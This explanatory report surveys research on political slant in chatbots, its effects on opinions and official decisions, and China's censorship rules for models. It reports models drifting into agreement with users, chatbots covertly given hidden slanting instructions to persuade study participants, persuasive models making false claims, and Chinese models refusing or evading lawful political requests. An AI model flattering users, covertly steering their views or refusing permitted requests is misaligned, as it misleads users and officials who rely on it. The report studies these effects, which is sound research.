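The extra pairs have to differ from the first hundred. Ten rewordings of one request about abortion would probably all get the same treatment, so they would add much less information than ten requests on separate subjects. Anthropic's 1,350 pairs average nine per topic, so its results are less certain than they would be if each pair covered a separate topic. An agency that tests 20 topics separately can also expect about one to have a p-value below 0.05 by chance, even if the model has no slant.

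The test requires a separate count of refusals for each side. Sonnet 5's 4.7% refusal rate combines both sides, so it could in principle be consistent with a one-sided pattern, although Anthropic adds that the model rarely declined requests from either perspective.

### Realistic questions with a model as grader

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, chose questions closer to the ones its users ask. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, from immigration to parenting. Each topic has one neutral question, two liberal ones and two conservative ones, with one of each pair worded mildly and the other emotionally charged. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative question begins with the claim that the country is being invaded.

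A second model, GPT-5 thinking, graded each answer for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's viewpoint (for example, by putting the user's words in scare quotes), amplifying the user's political stance, presenting political opinions as the tested model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason. It then gave each answer an overall score from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

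OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the two versions of GPT-5 scored about 30% lower. Even the sample answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate its idea of objectivity did not score zero. A score of 0.1 therefore does not mean that 10% of answers were biased. The scale is useful mainly for comparing models marked by the same grader.

OpenAI's models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones. Charged liberal questions biased the answers more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI found that the models rarely dismissed a user's views, so the bias was presumably mostly towards agreeing with the user. If so, liberals who asked charged questions were more likely than conservatives who did to get an answer that took their side. A test using only neutral questions would miss this slant.

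OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. Those responses include recipes, computer code and homework, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 1,000 were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that one in ten political responses was biased.

MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative watchdog, disputed that bias appears mainly when users ask loaded questions. It said its own prompts were entirely neutral, such as one asking ChatGPT to name in one word the party more responsible for that year's government shutdown. Although calmly worded, that prompt is a forced choice of the kind that Röttger and colleagues criticised, and no single word could be a balanced answer. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) explained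 that companies were publishing results on bias because critics in both parties wanted proof that models were unbiased, and because it was unclear how a developer could show that it complied with the July 2025 order on "woke" AI.

### Ratings by people of both parties

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College, with Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford, put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They then asked Americans to judge the answers by comparing them in pairs, without seeing the models' names. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people, or about 18 each.

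*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker one in those of seven. People perceived the most slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as much as in Google's. xAI's models came second, although Musk has complained about "woke" chatbots. On average, people's ratings of the models from Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

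In one answer that people saw as slanted, a model made by Alibaba said the United States should abolish the death penalty because "human life is always valuable", without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people rated the answers as less slanted and of higher quality.

The agreement between Republicans and Democrats is the strongest part of this evidence. Republicans might call any answer they disliked left-leaning, but Democrats had no obvious reason to say that about answers closer to their own views. Still, the method measures only perceived slant. Hall acknowledged that a wrong answer can seem neutral and a correct one can seem slanted, and that facts or principles may sometimes have to outweigh perceptions. Most of the questions were about values, which limits this problem, but it would remain on a subject such as vaccines.

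After OpenAI responded to the study, the researchers told Fox Business they accepted that companies were trying to be neutral (*AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*). They said they had not set out to judge motives and that, whatever the reasons, "the models look left-slanted to users by default".

### The Washington Post's test of 2026

The best-known recent results come from the Washington Post, which tested in summer 2026 whether popular chatbots gave balanced answers on controversial subjects (Hindi, 2026, *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*). The newspaper used questions designed by researchers and told each model to answer in 30 words or fewer. A reporter then marked each answer as containing a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the percentages, and The Decoder's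 *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the model versions.

| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (SpaceX) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

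Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its Arya model on "conservative principles", so Arya's result suggests that a developer's stated politics do not reliably carry over to its model.

The percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions. At that size, GPT-5.5 gave 24 left-only answers and one right-only answer, enough to show that it leaned left on this test. Grok gave 12 left-only and 10 right-only answers, a split too close to show a lean in either direction (sign test, p of about 0.8). The results therefore don't support the headline claim that every chatbot leaned left.

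Whether Grok's row shows balance depends on whether balance is measured across subjects or within each answer. Mediaite grouped Grok with Gemini as by far the most balanced models, which is fair if left-leaning answers on some subjects can offset right-leaning answers on others. But Grok gave one-sided answers 73% of the time. According to The Decoder, its answer on transgender rights was exclusively right-leaning and matched Musk's public position. Left-leaning answers on other subjects don't offset that for a user who asks only about transgender rights.

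According to Mediaite, Google replied that it had built Gemini to give balanced answers without taking an ideological side. Anthropic said it trains Claude to treat different viewpoints equally and tests for bias before every launch. OpenAI, SpaceX, DeepSeek and Gab did not respond.

The most detailed criticism came from *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that reran the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. With the Post's instructions, the results were similar. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 62% of the time without the 30-word limit, and 34% of the time without any of the Post's instructions. The essay then dropped questions that did not divide the parties, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources. It kept only those on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30%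 of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. GPT-5.5's left-only share fell to 16%. Over the same steps, Claude's fell from 38% to 17%, then 9%, then zero.

The objection to the questions is sound, because most Republicans also oppose wars of conquest, and a model that argues only against such wars has not taken the Democrats' side. The objection to the word limit is overstated. Few people ask a chatbot for 30 words, but an official may well want one line for a briefing, and the limit shows which argument the model gives when it has room for only one.

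A commenter on the essay pointed out that a model could present both sides and still always come down on the left. The essay's author had tested for this by having two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, regrade the answers to the remaining questions under stricter rules. They judged 67% of GPT-5.5's answers to be at least somewhat left of centre, but only 11% solidly left. For Claude, they judged 16% centre-left and 81% even-handed. The critic's own data therefore support a mostly moderate left lean in GPT-5.5 and a much smaller one in Claude.

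### Why the rankings disagree

Gemini did very well on the tests by Anthropic, the Stanford group and the Post, but came last of five models on a benchmark from Vetto, a commercial tester. In Vetto's benchmark, simulated users with various political views put sustained pressure on a model over a conversation, and a panel of four models judges whether the model holds its position and avoids endorsing the user's. Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the time on a single try, Claude Opus 4.8 57%, Claude Fable 5 55%, GPT-5.5 34% and a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro 30%. The most common failure was drifting towards the user's opinion.

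These results can all be right. Anthropic and the Post looked at one answer to each request, and a model that gives a balanced first answer may still give way to a user who keeps arguing. Vetto has only 54 scenarios, six for each of nine political types, so the gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is about one scenario, which is too small to be meaningful. The gap between Grok and Gemini is too large to dismiss for this reason.

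Some alarming figures combine slant with other faults. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Their answers about elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection" 90% of the time, so an answer that treated both parties fairly but cited a poor source would count as a failure. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, which is arguably the more serious finding for voters.

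The evidence for a left lean is fairly consistent for OpenAI's models, which ranked as the most slanted in both the Stanford study and the Post's test, a year apart. It is much weaker for Gemini and unsettled for Grok, which xAI has repeatedly altered. DeepSeek's models seemed neutral to Americans in 2025, but in 2026 V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments 70% of the time. The model, questions and scoring all differed between those two tests, so the results can't show whether DeepSeek's slant changed. Developers have since replaced most of the tested versions, and a score for one version is weak evidence about the next.

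### Where is the centre?

Each method needs a standard of neutrality, and the choice of standard can determine the result. For example, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both argued against the death penalty. The Decoder contrasts their answers with Gallup polls showing that most Americans have supported it for decades. The answers lean left relative to American opinion, but a European reader might find them conventional.

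The standard for slant also changes over time. The LessWrong essay points out that Republicans used to cite the evidence against tariffs with pride, and that it now counts as left-leaning. A model could therefore appear to have shifted left even if its answers stayed the same.

Paired-prompt tests avoid some of this difficulty because they check only whether a model treats both sides equally. But someone still has to choose the pairs, and mirrored requests are not always a fair comparison. If asked for evidence that vaccines cause autism and for evidence that they do not, an honest model cannot make the two answers equally strong. The Decoder raises a similar objection to the Post's method, because some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus. Anthropic's averages also give every topic equal weight, regardless of how much voters care about it.

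### Is the judge neutral?

OpenAI used a version of GPT-5 to grade GPT-5, and Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude. To check for favouritism, Anthropic had other models grade a sample of the same answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness in 92% of cases, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. This is decent evidence that Claude did not simply favour itself, especially since it scored Gemini and Grok slightly higher than itself.

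Agreement does not show that the graders are neutral, though. Two models trained on similar web text and rated by similar people could agree about nearly everything because they share a slant. Graders can also differ over what fairness requires. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite but did not do what the user had asked, while Claude failed such pairs. Llama 4's very low score is therefore partly due to Claude's stricter standard.

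Models can misjudge the political leaning of text. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had models label news articles by political leaning and found that they often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content and only 2.0% of far-right content. A grader with this fault would find a left slant in neutral answers, which may make other models look more left-leaning than they are. Both detection rates are so low that the task was plainly too hard for these models, whatever their politics. Having people from both parties grade a sample of the answers would be a better check than adding a third model, but Hall said surveys as large as the Stanford group's were too expensive to run regularly.

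### Do developers train to the test?

OpenAI and Anthropic openly train their models, to some extent, for the behaviour that their tests of slant measure. OpenAI wrote that it built its evaluation to "test and train our models". Anthropic rewards Claude in training for traits such as discussing politics so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. It also uses Claude's system prompt to ask for much the same behaviour that its test measures.

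A company that wants an even-handed model ought to train for one, so this is not dishonest. But a model may learn to handle familiar kinds of request and remain slanted on others. Anthropic has published its test questions so that others can check its work, but any developer could also train on them, either deliberately or unintentionally by collecting them from the web. A buyer would learn more from questions that no developer had seen, which is one reason for a government to want the right to run its own tests.

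### Do the results carry over to agency work?

Most of the tests pose short questions as if from a member of the public, whereas agencies use models to summarise documents, sort correspondence and draft text, often with their own instructions and sources. The findings of Sakhawat and colleagues suggest that an agency using a model to sort news coverage or public comments by viewpoint could get a distorted count, even if the same model showed no slant in conversations about politics.

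The version tested may also differ from the one an agency uses. Anthropic's scores are for Claude with the system prompt from its consumer app. Customers who connect their own software to the model do not have to use that prompt and can configure Claude to reflect their own views. Anthropic encourages them to adopt its wording on even-handedness, but if an agency did not, the published scores would not apply to its version.

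Another gap is web search, which OpenAI left out of its evaluation because it involves separate systems for choosing sources. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 92% and 95% of Anthropic's test questions about the 2026 midterm elections. Much of an answer about current politics may therefore depend on which web pages are chosen.

An agency could adapt the mirrored method to its own work. For the proposed wage rule, it might assemble 50 comments in favour and 50 against, matched for length and quality, and have the model summarise them using the office's real instructions and software. Staff would count how many arguments from each side appeared in the summary. They would then repeat the test with the comments in a different order, and on enough other rules for a sign test to be informative. This would detect omitted arguments, but not whether the model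 avoids criticising a government. Testing for that requires questions about rulers instead of parties.

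## Does a slanted model change what people believe or decide?

In experiments, slanted models have changed what people think or do by anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 percentage points. Much of this variation depends on whether people had come to discuss the subject on which the model was slanted.

### Playing mayor with a biased adviser

For *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues recruited 299 Americans online, half Republicans and half Democrats. They randomly gave each person a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. All three were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with hidden text added to the user's messages to set the slant, and the researchers did not tell participants this until the end.

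In one task, participants gave their opinions on obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. They then asked a chatbot about the subject and gave their opinions again. On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats' odds of a larger rightward shift were about 2.7 times as high with the conservative chatbot as with the neutral one. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative chatbot raised those odds about fourfold in both parties. The liberal chatbot had no extra effect on these topics, possibly because the neutral one also moved people to the left.

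In the other task, each participant played a mayor dividing leftover money among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare, got the chatbot's feedback on a first draft, and then made a final decision. Democrats with the conservative chatbot cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans with the liberal chatbot raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. The chatbots all used much the same rhetorical techniques but stressed different considerations, such as the safety of citizens or a more equitable society.

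About 54% of the people who used a biased chatbot recognised that it was biased, but Fisher and colleagues found no sign that recognising the bias protected them from its influence. People who said they knew more about AI than most were swayed less in one comparison, but the budget task showed only marginal signs of the same effect. The researchers suggest AI education as a remedy, but a weak correlation in small groups is thin evidence for it.

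The slant was also stronger than that of most commercial products, because the hidden text told the chatbot which side to take on each topic. The researchers measured opinions only immediately afterwards, so the experiment cannot show whether the changes lasted.

### Eight weeks of hints

Few people discuss covenant marriage with a chatbot outside an experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tried to measure the effect of a slanted model in everyday use. They built a chatbot platform, paid registered voters in three states to use it regularly, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

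For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone. It did so in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of those two also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each person's view.

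The eight weeks of hints moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller figure runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the hints may not have changed any votes.

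The covert chatbot raised UBI in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. This rarity explains only part of the gap between the covert and open chatbots' effects. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who encountered the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the group's average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people it reached, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hints were also short, with a median of 54 words about UBI per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

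Although the effort was restrained, people in the covert group rated the platform as slightly more biased than the control group did and were slightly less willing to keep using it. Both groups used it about equally during the study.

### What a model can do when told to persuade

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how much people and leading AI models could change someone's views when they tried as hard as they could. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations, each with either a person or a model as the persuader. The first three experiments concerned ten British policy questions, and the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Compared with a chat about something non-political, the models raised agreement by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised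 it by 8.3 points after researching the subjects in advance.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which covered seven models and 19,145 people, found that models also outperformed campaign advertisements.

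The models' advantage over the debaters seems to come from volume. The models averaged 294 words per reply and the debaters averaged 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human reply length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants could barely tell when a partner was making false claims.

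### Why the results differ

Fisher's participants did not know about the slant either, so secrecy alone does not explain the weak effect of the UBI hints. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test in which they paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. They instructed it to present social media favourably to some participants, while the rest got a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of eight weeks of hints, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. A covertly slanted chatbot can evidently persuade people who have come to talk about the subject. When they have come to talk about something else, it has to wait for a relevant moment to raise the subject, or they may notice the slant.

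A chatbot can persuade people even when they know they are talking to an AI. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment, published in *Nature*, in which talking for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) adds that all the participants knew they were talking to an AI.

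A company could get more chances to influence users by slanting its model on every political subject instead of one. Velez and colleagues did not test this, but they cite a September 2026 Anthropic analysis in which only about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Even a broad slant would therefore be irrelevant to most conversations, and it would give auditors more altered answers to find.

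When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect on donations after about four and a half months. The comparison between 1 point and 21 therefore probably exaggerates the lasting difference, because the 21 points were measured right after a conversation, whereas the 1 point came from hints given over the previous eight weeks. Velez and colleagues dropped a planned follow-up survey, so they cannot say how much of the 21 points would have lasted even a month.

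### Models that nobody told to persuade

Most of these experiments used models instructed to take a side. The slants in ordinary commercial models are usually milder, and the evidence that they change opinions is much weaker.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, randomly assigned American voters to discuss a policy issue with a model. When the researchers told the model to argue one side, it moved opinion by more than 10 percentage points compared with conversations where it had no such instruction. In those uninstructed conversations, they detected no shift towards the model's own position, and their estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect they had decided in advance to count as meaningful.

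An earlier experiment found a shift in voters' preferences even though the models were not instructed to persuade. Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, recruited 935 registered voters and had most of them discuss Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4. After five exchanges, Biden's lead in the sample had grown from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The models consistently favoured Biden, but Potter and colleagues left the cause of the shift open. Even a fair account of a candidate's policies can change someone's vote.

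*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most relevant of these studies for a government office, because it tested summaries. In the study, 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle general strike of 1919 and a student protest movement of 1968, either in Wikipedia's version or in one by OpenAI's GPT-4o. All the summaries were factually accurate. On a five-point scale from extremely conservative to extremely liberal, people who read GPT-4o's default summaries gave answers 0.10 points more liberal than Wikipedia's readers did. A deliberately liberal framing shifted answers 0.21 points in the liberal direction, and a deliberately conservative one shifted them 0.11 points in the conservative direction.

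The effect of the default summaries was not statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately, and it is evidence of a slant only relative to Wikipedia. An ordinary lean like the one the Washington Post measured therefore probably shifts opinion slightly, if at all, while a deliberate slant can shift it much more.

### Do warnings help?

Warning people about a model's bias sometimes helps them resist its influence. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive for people who had first read a short warning that it was biased against their side. Because ChatGPT was correcting a misconception, the warning made people more resistant to accurate information.

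Biased writing assistants can shift users' opinions even when users are warned about the bias. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write about social media, some with an assistant that suggested text favouring one side. The assistant changed both what its users wrote and the opinions they later gave in a survey. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, found the same pattern in two more experiments with 2,582 people. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Most participants did not notice the bias, and neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the shift.

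The difference may arise because people can discount an argument from a chatbot they distrust, whereas a suggestion they accept becomes part of their own writing. This matters for agencies because officials use these tools to draft text as well as to get answers. Experience with AI may not protect them, since Aldahoul and colleagues found that people familiar with LLMs were no harder to persuade.

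### Officials and public help lines

There is very little direct evidence about officials. None of these experiments gave working civil servants politically slanted summaries or advice and then recorded what they decided. The "mayors" in Fisher's experiment were online volunteers with nothing at stake, while a real budget usually passes through colleagues, lawyers and elected politicians. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of public employees in several countries, found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini dominate, mostly because individual workers adopted them. Public employees are therefore likely to be exposed to commercial models, but the finding does not show whether those models influence them.

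The experiments still give some reason for concern. The hints about UBI had little effect partly because the subject seldom came up, but many requests in a policy office are about policy. An official who asks for a summary of comments on a wage rule is more like the people Velez and colleagues paid to discuss social media than like someone planning a trip. The slanted text would not need to be part of a conversation, since Argyle (2025) found little evidence that dialogue persuades people much better than a single generic message. Velez and colleagues point out that users may abandon a chatbot that seems biased, but an official whose agency has bought only one model cannot easily do that.

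A public help line is probably less risky in most conversations. Asking America.gov how to replace a Social Security card leaves little room for a slanted answer, and a passing political remark would probably have as little effect as the UBI hints. The risk is greater when people ask directly about a disputed subject, as they did about the 2020 election. The answer then comes from an official government site, and none of these experiments tested whether that makes people more likely to believe it.

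When thousands of officials share one model, their errors may also stop cancelling out. Suppose 1,000 officials each decide what share of a budget should go to education, and each is typically wrong by about 5 percentage points in a random direction. The error in their average would typically be only about 5 ÷ √1,000, or 0.16 points. If they all use a model that lowers each official's figure by 3 points, the average will be about 3 points too low, however many officials there are. Real officials already share some biases, so their errors would cancel less completely than in this example even without the model. One advantage of a shared slant is that correcting the model would correct it for everyone.

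A summary can also change a decision without changing anyone's political views. For example, an official may approve a wage rule if the summary leaves out that small employers objected to it. Most persuasion experiments would miss this effect because they measure opinions.

The evidence on whether summaries are slanted in practice is mixed. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that summaries of articles from 15 news outlets consistently had less political bias than the originals. But *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) found that a model's summary can introduce framing that a human-written summary of the same article lacks. News articles are also an imperfect substitute for the public comments that agencies have to summarise.

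## How do governments build censorship into models, and does it spread?

Most of the slants described so far came from companies' choices. In China, the government sets political requirements for chatbots by law, and companies have to show that their models meet them before release. China is the best-documented case of government-imposed censorship in AI because its rules are public and researchers have tested many Chinese models.

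### China's rules for chatbots

The main text is China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), issued jointly by seven central government agencies and in effect since August 15, 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", an official list that includes patriotism and harmony. It bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. It also bans obscenity, false information, and the promotion of terrorism and ethnic hatred, some of which democracies restrict too. The clause about the nation's image is probably the broadest, because accurate criticism of the government could violate it.

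Other articles cover the stages at which a slant can enter a model. Developers must use training data from lawful sources and improve its "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". They must also write rules for data labellers, train them and spot-check their work. If a service produces illegal content, the company has to stop generating it, retrain the model to correct the fault and report the matter to the authorities. Inspectors can require the company to explain where its training data came from and how people labelled it.

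Article 17 requires any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the government. The Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not directly govern someone elsewhere who downloads a Chinese model. Foreign services that break the rules can face "technical measures", which in practice means blocking.

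The Measures do not specify how a company can prove that its model complies. A standards committee called TC260 supplied the details in February 2024 in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. According to a translator's note from CSET, this document became the basis for *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China that took effect on November 1, 2025.

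According to a compliance guide by Tech Jacks Solutions, the standard sets out 31 categories of risk, a 5% limit on illegal or harmful material in a source of training data, a library of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Many of the risk categories, such as discrimination and the theft of trade secrets, have nothing to do with politics.

The 2024 document also set pass rates. A model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 or more test questions. It also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it was supposed to decline, and no more than 5% of a set it was supposed to answer. This last set included questions about China's political system and history, so a developer could not pass by making the model refuse everything political. The developer had to teach the model acceptable answers, which users may find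 harder to recognise as censorship than refusals.

The standard is formally a recommendation, but a company that ignored it would presumably struggle to pass the compulsory assessment. The system has grown quickly. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, counted 238 registrations in 2024. By November 2025 the total had reached 611 AI services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS, a Central European research institute. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, raised the fines that the Measures rely on.

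The regulator also enforces the rules after release. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu quote the regulator's public report on a campaign from April to July 2025. According to the report, the company BaiChuan stopped training on "questionable data sources", and two others, 360 and DeepInsight, improved their software for blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

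### What Chinese models refuse and get wrong

In a 2026 article in the peer-reviewed journal *PNAS Nexus*, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that were censored on social media. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan's model refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

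Some of the answers were false, which is worse than a refusal because a reader who doesn't know the subject has no reason to suspect an error or censorship. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. This could be an ordinary error caused by a lack of training text about Liu, but that text could be missing because of censorship.

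Pan and Xu tested whether something other than government rules could explain the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models weren't simply worse or more cautious about everything. Switching from Chinese to English lowered refusals, but by much less than the gap. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was also the only one released before the Measures took effect. However, it is a single model with academic origins, and Pan and Xu say their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

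In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a more controlled comparison. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government. When asked in English, four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. For example, Moonshot's Kimi offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the petition was in China.

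Liu and colleagues also compared requests to express an opinion with requests to organise other people. Earlier research on Chinese social media had found that censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could mobilise people. The models similarly refused 24% of requests to express support for the government and 54% of requests to organise support for it. But they were less selective than human censors, and refused 42% of requests that merely criticised the government. When asked to classify requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four models correctly recognised 95% of the critical ones as involving no mobilisation, so the refusals didn't come from an inability to tell criticism from mobilisation.

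Counting refusals can miss much of the censorship. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, 23% of the political answers avoided the request without openly refusing it, compared with 2% in English. A low overall refusal rate can also hide refusals on politically sensitive topics. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested models on material from Wikipedia and found that DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese, compared with 3.9% for GPT-4.1. But the topics it listed for DeepSeek's refusals included freedom of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals.

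### The US government's evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measures how often a model repeats Chinese Communist Party narratives. Its first evaluation, reported in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), compared DeepSeek's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. According to NIST, DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the others. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* puts the absolute rate for DeepSeek V3.1 at only 5% in English and 12% in Chinese.

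CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model, in November 2025. In Chinese, Kimi agreed with about 26% of party talking points, similar to DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It agreed with 7% in English and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions since its first evaluation, so these scores can't show whether Kimi was more censored than V3.1.

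CAISI's censorship score measures repeated talking points rather than refusals, so a model that refused every question about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre might do well while telling the user nothing. Pan and Xu's refusal counts complement CAISI's evaluations by measuring that behavior. CAISI is part of a government that sees China as its main rival in AI, but academic studies have reached the same broad conclusion.

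### Filter or model?

A Chinese chatbot may refuse a question because a filter in the app blocked the answer or because its developer trained it to refuse. If the model is open-weight, researchers can distinguish these causes by asking the same question in the company's app and on a copy running on their own computers, without the company's filters or hidden instructions. If only the app refuses, the cause is probably a filter or an instruction, but if the copy also refuses, the cause is in the model's parameters. The app and the copy need to use the same version of the model, since the company may have updated the app after publishing the model.

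Some censorship is built into the model itself, and some is added by the service that hosts it. In manual tests of the hosted apps, Pan and Xu found that Ernie Bot responded to certain questions by suggesting a change of subject, and the earlier conversation then disappeared. Alibaba's hosted Qwen service sometimes returned an error code showing that a separate content check had blocked the request. Liu and colleagues counted such blocks as refusals, so their 86% figure doesn't measure how much of the censorship would remain in a downloaded copy.

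Some of the censorship clearly remains when DeepSeek's models run outside the company's own app. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions on Facebook and Instagram, ran the models on a US cloud service with the additional content filters switched off. It asked them whether various leaders and institutions deserved support, were doing a good job or gave people good reasons to protest. DeepSeek V3.2 favoured the Chinese side in all 60 of its answers about China, and R1 did so in 84% of its 56 answers. A filter in DeepSeek's app cannot explain these results.

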